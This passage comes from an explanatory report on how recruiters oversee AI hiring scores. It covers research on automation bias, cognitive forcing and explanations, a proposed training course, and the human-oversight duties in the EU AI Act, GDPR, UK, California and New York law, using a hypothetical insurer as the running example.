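The range for Pike's future performance is so wide that it would overlap with almost every other applicant's, so showing it wouldn't help a recruiter choose. Ranges are more useful for showing when two scores are too close to separate. With the language-model tool that Tarn tested earlier, for example, the screen could mark applicants within 11 points of each other as tied.

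### Judging before seeing the advice

*To Trust or to Think* mainly tested cognitive forcing designs, which make people think before they accept advice. One group gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the advice. Another had to click a button to see the advice, and a third waited 30 seconds for it. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

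| | No advice | Advice and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing helped people resist bad advice, but it did not improve their overall performance. When the advice was bad, they still followed it about half the time and did much worse than people who had no advice. The advice was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was good, people chose the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time with cognitive forcing, compared with 72 per cent when they saw the advice at once. Cognitive forcing apparently led people to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

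The method may not work for harder professional decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Tarn needs its recruiters' first estimates for the override log anyway, so any reduction in automation bias would be a bonus.

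### When explanations help

Explanations may help reviewers spot mistakes, but they can also make wrong advice more convincing. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. For example, a recruiter can quickly check an explanation such as "no driving licence (see the second page of the CV)", but to check "strong leadership potential" she would have to assess the whole application herself.

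Kalff and Simbeck tested three kinds of explanation on their HR managers. After the plain dashboard, each manager saw a second version that listed the important features behind a score, showed what would have to change for a different result, or described the ranking criteria. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of five without and with the explanation. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

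| Explanation | Low self-rated AI knowledge | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| What would change the result | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Only one of the nine groups clearly improved. It had started with the lowest score, so part of its improvement may have been a return to normal. Everyone saw the plain dashboard first and no group saw it twice, so tiredness may also have caused some of the declines.

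On average, though, the managers rated the dashboard as more trustworthy, understandable and useful with each kind of explanation. An employer that chooses software by asking recruiters which explanations they like could therefore buy a product that the recruiters understand less well. It should also ask them factual questions about what the screen shows.

### Learning from outcomes

Telling people how each case turned out can make them worse at using a formula. Neumann and colleagues review five studies in which people saw the outcome after each prediction. In four of them, people relied less on the formula after this feedback. In the fifth, with 900 hiring professionals, feedback had almost no effect. The likely reason for the drop is algorithm aversion, since feedback shows people the formula's errors.

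Feedback in hiring is also incomplete, because employers see outcomes only for the people they hire (the selective labels problem), and it arrives late. By the time Tarn learns whether a new employee has stayed a year, the recruiter may have forgotten why she chose him.

Practice cases avoid the delay. Tarn could take 40 past hires whose outcomes it knows, hide the outcomes, and ask recruiters to predict who stayed. It could then show each recruiter how many she and the formula each got right, instead of revealing the cases one at a time. The cases would still exclude people Tarn rejected, and nobody has shown that this method works with recruiters. But training with practice and personal feedback has worked for related problems. *Debiasing Decisions* tested a computer game and a video on biases such as anchoring and confirmation bias. The game reduced bias by at least 32 per cent immediately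 and 24 per cent two months later, while the video reduced it by at least 19 per cent both times.

### A short course

HR magazines offer little advice on getting people to use better selection methods. Neumann and colleagues found 207 articles on selection published from 2005 to 2020 in publications that HR professionals commonly read, but only ten discussed the problem. Those ten mostly recommended training in interview questions or awareness of unconscious bias, and only one suggested using a formula to shortlist candidates. Bias training may not help staff read scores better, since taking an implicit association test did not significantly reduce people's reliance on biased software in an experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

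Tarn could teach the course below in a day. To test whether it works, Tarn could train a randomly chosen half of its recruiters first, and a month later give all of them the same practice cases, some with right recommendations and some with wrong ones.

| Lesson | Exercise | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What the number means | Identify each figure on the company's own screen as a probability, percentile, test mark or similarity score, or say that the screen doesn't make this clear | Untested |
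| How much a score can predict | Compare the validity of the company's test with that of other methods, side by side | Tested: changed HR professionals' preferences, but nobody measured their decisions |
| Why a consistent rule helps | Watch a ten-minute video, then predict outcomes with a formula available | Tested, mostly on students: the gain in accuracy had faded after a month |
| Judging independently | Write down an estimate before opening the score | Tested outside hiring: mixed results |
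| Finding errors | Compare essential requirements with CVs, some of which the software has misread | Untested; a general warning increased checking but didn't improve choices |
| When to override | Start from the score, estimate the likelihood ratio of a new fact, and compare the result with the cost threshold | Untested |
| Learning from outcomes | Predict 40 past cases and see the total result at the end | Untested in hiring |

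## What must a reviewer know and be able to do by law?

European Union law comes closest to listing what a reviewer must know. Under the AI Act, a 2024 regulation, vendors must design hiring software so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. Employers must assign this oversight to competent people. These duties start in December 2027 for most hiring software. Neither they nor the main British and American rules include a test of whether a particular recruiter is competent.

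### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most software that scores applicants. In the Act, the vendor is the "provider" and the employer is the "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current text of the human oversight rule, which lists five things a high-risk system must enable a reviewer to do. Suppose Tarn Insurance, a British company, also hires claims handlers in Dublin, where the Act applies.

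| Article 14(4) | What it could mean for Tarn's recruiter |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the developer trained it on office staff, and notices if it rejects twice as many people after an update |
| (b) Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | She knows that a "recommended" label may lead her to skim the CV |
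| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether Joan Pike's 62 is a probability, a percentile or a match score |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can interview someone ranked 140th |
| (e) Intervene in its operation or stop it | She can halt automatic rejection emails |

Article 14 puts these duties on the vendor, not the recruiter. If the screen shows 62 without explaining what the number measures, the vendor may breach point (c) however well Tarn trains its staff. The vendor can build safeguards into the software or specify measures for the employer to take, and has to do only what is "appropriate and proportionate".

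Point (b) requires less than the others, because a recruiter can be aware of automation bias and still follow bad advice. In the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a warning about errors led people to check more but did not significantly improve their choices. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness. They also note that it is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions, and that the legislative history doesn't explain why. A course that covered only the bias named in Article 14 would leave out algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake.

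Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act's division of responsibility doesn't match the causes of automation bias. The vendor has to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the employer decides how much time a recruiter gets, such as four minutes to read five CVs.

### What the employer must provide

Employers, as deployers, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

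An employer can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A well-trained recruiter lacks authority if a manager has to approve every override and never does, and she lacks support if she has to review 400 applications in an afternoon. Article 26 doesn't define "necessary". It sets no qualification, number of training hours or maximum caseload, and it leaves the employer free to organise its own staff and resources.

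The employer must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must tell applicants that it is using the system to help make decisions about them, and tell employees and their representatives before using such a system at work.

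Employers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for checking a forecast like Pike's, since nobody knows after six months whether she will stay a year. The logs also needn't include the recruiter's first estimate, which Tarn needs for its override log. Tarn would have to plan a fuller record itself and keep it for longer, within data protection law's limits on keeping applicants' information.

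### A weaker duty to train staff

Article 4 of the AI Act concerns "AI literacy" and applies to AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. From February 2025, it required companies to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, weakened this duty. Companies must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual.

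The European Parliament and Council's amending regulation, known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the reasons in its preamble. Companies and others had reported that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation, and data indicated that it added to the burden on smaller firms in particular.

So Tarn would probably still comply with Article 4 if it ran a training session and found that half its recruiters still mistook a percentile for a probability. It would be harder to argue that those recruiters had the "necessary competence" under Article 26. The new sentence about not guaranteeing a level of literacy limits only the Article 4 duty, so it doesn't excuse an employer for assigning oversight of the output to someone who can't read it.

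Earlier EU guidance on AI literacy was also very general. According to Linklaters' *EU guidance suggests firms may need to train clients and service providers*, training had to cover at least what AI is, whether the organisation is a provider or a deployer, and risks such as hallucinations (false statements generated by AI). It also had to suit the staff's knowledge and the setting. A recruiter could learn all these topics without learning how to check a score's calibration.

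### When the rules start

The high-risk rules for recruitment and staff management were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, since the new date doesn't depend on whether the standards are ready.

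Many employers may not have to comply even then. If a system was on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. A system counts as on the market once the first unit of its type and model has gone on sale, so an employer could buy an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 and have no Article 26 duties for it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

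Much will depend on what counts as a significant change, especially for vendors such as Talenteria that update their software every month. A new button is presumably minor, while a new language model that scores applicants differently looks more like a change of design. Employers should ask vendors whether they consider each update significant.

### Having a person decide is not an exemption

An employer can't avoid the high-risk rules by having a recruiter make every final decision, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May. A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which doesn't change when a human reviewer is added.

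One of the Commission's examples closely resembles Tarn's software. The system compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data, then produces scores, rankings and labels such as "high fit". Recruiters may review, override or add to its recommendations, but it is still high-risk because they use its scores as a primary input. A system that evaluates candidates needs only to "appreciably influence" the decision to be high-risk. For existing staff, a system counts as making decisions under the draft if a manager relies significantly on its output, even if the manager formally decides.

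The Act exempts some systems that do minor work, such as narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. Software that schedules interviews or checks whether a lawyer belongs to the bar can qualify. Software that scores or ranks people, or recommends what to do about a particular person, generally can't. A system on the high-risk list loses any exemption if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as performance at work.

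It is less clear whether resignation forecasts count as high-risk. The high-risk list covers decisions on the terms of employment, promotion and dismissal, as well as monitoring and evaluating staff. If Tarn used Colin Marsh's risk of leaving to decide whether to raise his pay, the list would probably cover the system. That would be less certain if his manager used the forecasts only to decide whom to ask about their workload.

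The draft also affects how employers check their reviewers. It exempts a tool that audits past hiring decisions using anonymised data, but not one that looks for unusual decisions while evaluating individual recruiters' personal characteristics, because such evaluation is profiling. If Tarn bought AI software to rate each recruiter's overrides, that software might be high-risk. Tarn could avoid this by comparing the overrides in an ordinary spreadsheet, though data protection law would still apply.

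### When a score counts as the decision

Employers in the EU already have to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions. For example, an employer may make such a decision if the person explicitly consents, but must then offer human intervention and a chance to contest it.

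Involving a human reviewer can remove a decision from the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR, but not from the AI Act's high-risk rules. EU data protection regulators said in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that the review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to rely on a reviewer in name only. The case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.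 Otherwise, people might be unable to get an explanation, because the agency would not owe them one under the rules on automated decisions and the bank might not know how the score was calculated.

The case was about credit, but the same reasoning could apply to a vendor that sends scores to employers. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The situation would look similar if Tarn's recruiter rejected everyone below 0.5 without opening their applications, but not if she read every application and often reached a different conclusion. The judgment doesn't define the boundary between these two situations, or settle how to treat the applicants ranked below 60th, whom the software never rejects but whose CVs nobody reads.

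The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22, and the new rules have been in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count. UK employers have more freedom than EU ones to automate significant decisions, provided they don't use especially sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about such decisions, and let them object and ask for a person to step in.

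### California, New York and other American rules

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions include an unusually direct statement of what a reviewer must know. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must:

- "know how to interpret and use the technology's output" to make the decision
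- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A business whose reviewers meet all three conditions doesn't have to follow the rules on automated decisions, such as those on notices and opt-outs, which apply from January 2027. This gives it a reason to train recruiters properly, but also to claim that they are competent without checking. A recruiter who thinks an 82 per cent match means an 82 per cent chance of success doesn't know how to interpret the output, so on a plain reading she doesn't count as human involvement, even if she reads the CV carefully.

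Whether New York City's Local Law 144 applies to a tool depends on how much weight its score carries. The law requires an independent bias audit and notice to candidates when an automated tool is used to "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring and promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

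The law applies if an employer gives a score 40 per cent of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30 per cent each. If all three count equally, the score doesn't outweigh the others, and the law may not apply. The weights are easy to check if the employer combines the results with a formula. A recruiter who combines them in her head usually can't say what weight she gave the score, and nobody else can easily find out. Employers also judge for themselves whether the law covers them. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for published audits from 391 employers and found 18, but they could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many were outside it.

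Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026, and employers there should check for further amendments before relying on any summary of the original.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, a man says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected each time. He claims that the software discriminated against him. In 2024 the judge allowed him to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because its software allegedly took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, but the first suggests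 that a vendor could be liable even if its customers formally make the decisions.

### What the texts leave open

The rules all use terms that an employer has to interpret for itself:

| Rule | Key term | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | "Necessary competence" | What the reviewer must know, and how anyone would test it |
| GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | "Draws strongly" | How often decisions must follow the score |
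| UK data protection law | "Meaningful human involvement" | How much time, information and skill this takes |
| California privacy regulations | Knowing how to interpret the output | How many mistakes a reviewer can make and still qualify |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | More weight than any other criterion | How to measure weight in holistic judgement, and whether the reviewer understands the score |

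Technical standards may eventually fill some of the gaps in the AI Act, since the law presumes that a high-risk system complies if it follows the EU's harmonised standards. But by October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The rest were still in development. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to current research on automation bias.

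A required number of overrides would be a poor standard, because the right number depends on how accurate the software is and what the reviewer knows. A recruiter could meet a 10 per cent quota by overruling good recommendations. A comprehension test would be more sensible. In Kalff and Simbeck's study, HR managers answered only two or three of five basic questions about a dashboard correctly. No law sets a pass mark, but an employer would struggle to defend relying on someone with that result to interpret the same dashboard.

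### Who takes the blame?

Critics argue that oversight duties make staff responsible for a task they can't do. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. If Tarn's software wrongly rejects hundreds of people, the company can blame the recruiter who approved the list, even though she had no time to read their applications.

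*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make flawed systems look acceptable without making them safe. He proposes requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economics researcher Johannes Walter similarly says that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

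The AI Act addresses part of this criticism. It places its duties, and the fines for breaking them, on vendors and employers. Article 14 treats oversight as a way to deal particularly with risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, so a vendor can't use a human reviewer to excuse poor data or low accuracy. The recruiter can also cite Article 26 against her employer. If she has no authority to override the software or no time to check it, Tarn has failed to give her what the law requires.

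Removing the reviewer would have drawbacks too. The hotline staff in Allegheny County caught many cases that the software had scored too low because of faulty data, and nobody would have caught them if the software had decided alone.

This reply is convincing about who is legally liable, but less so about whether oversight works. A company that pays the fine can still discipline the recruiter. Green calls for evidence that reviewers catch errors, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires it. Tarn could collect this evidence by adding practice applications with known mistakes to its recruiters' training and recording how many mistakes they find in the time they normally have. If they miss most of the mistakes, Tarn should change the software or the workload before it makes anyone responsible for the results.
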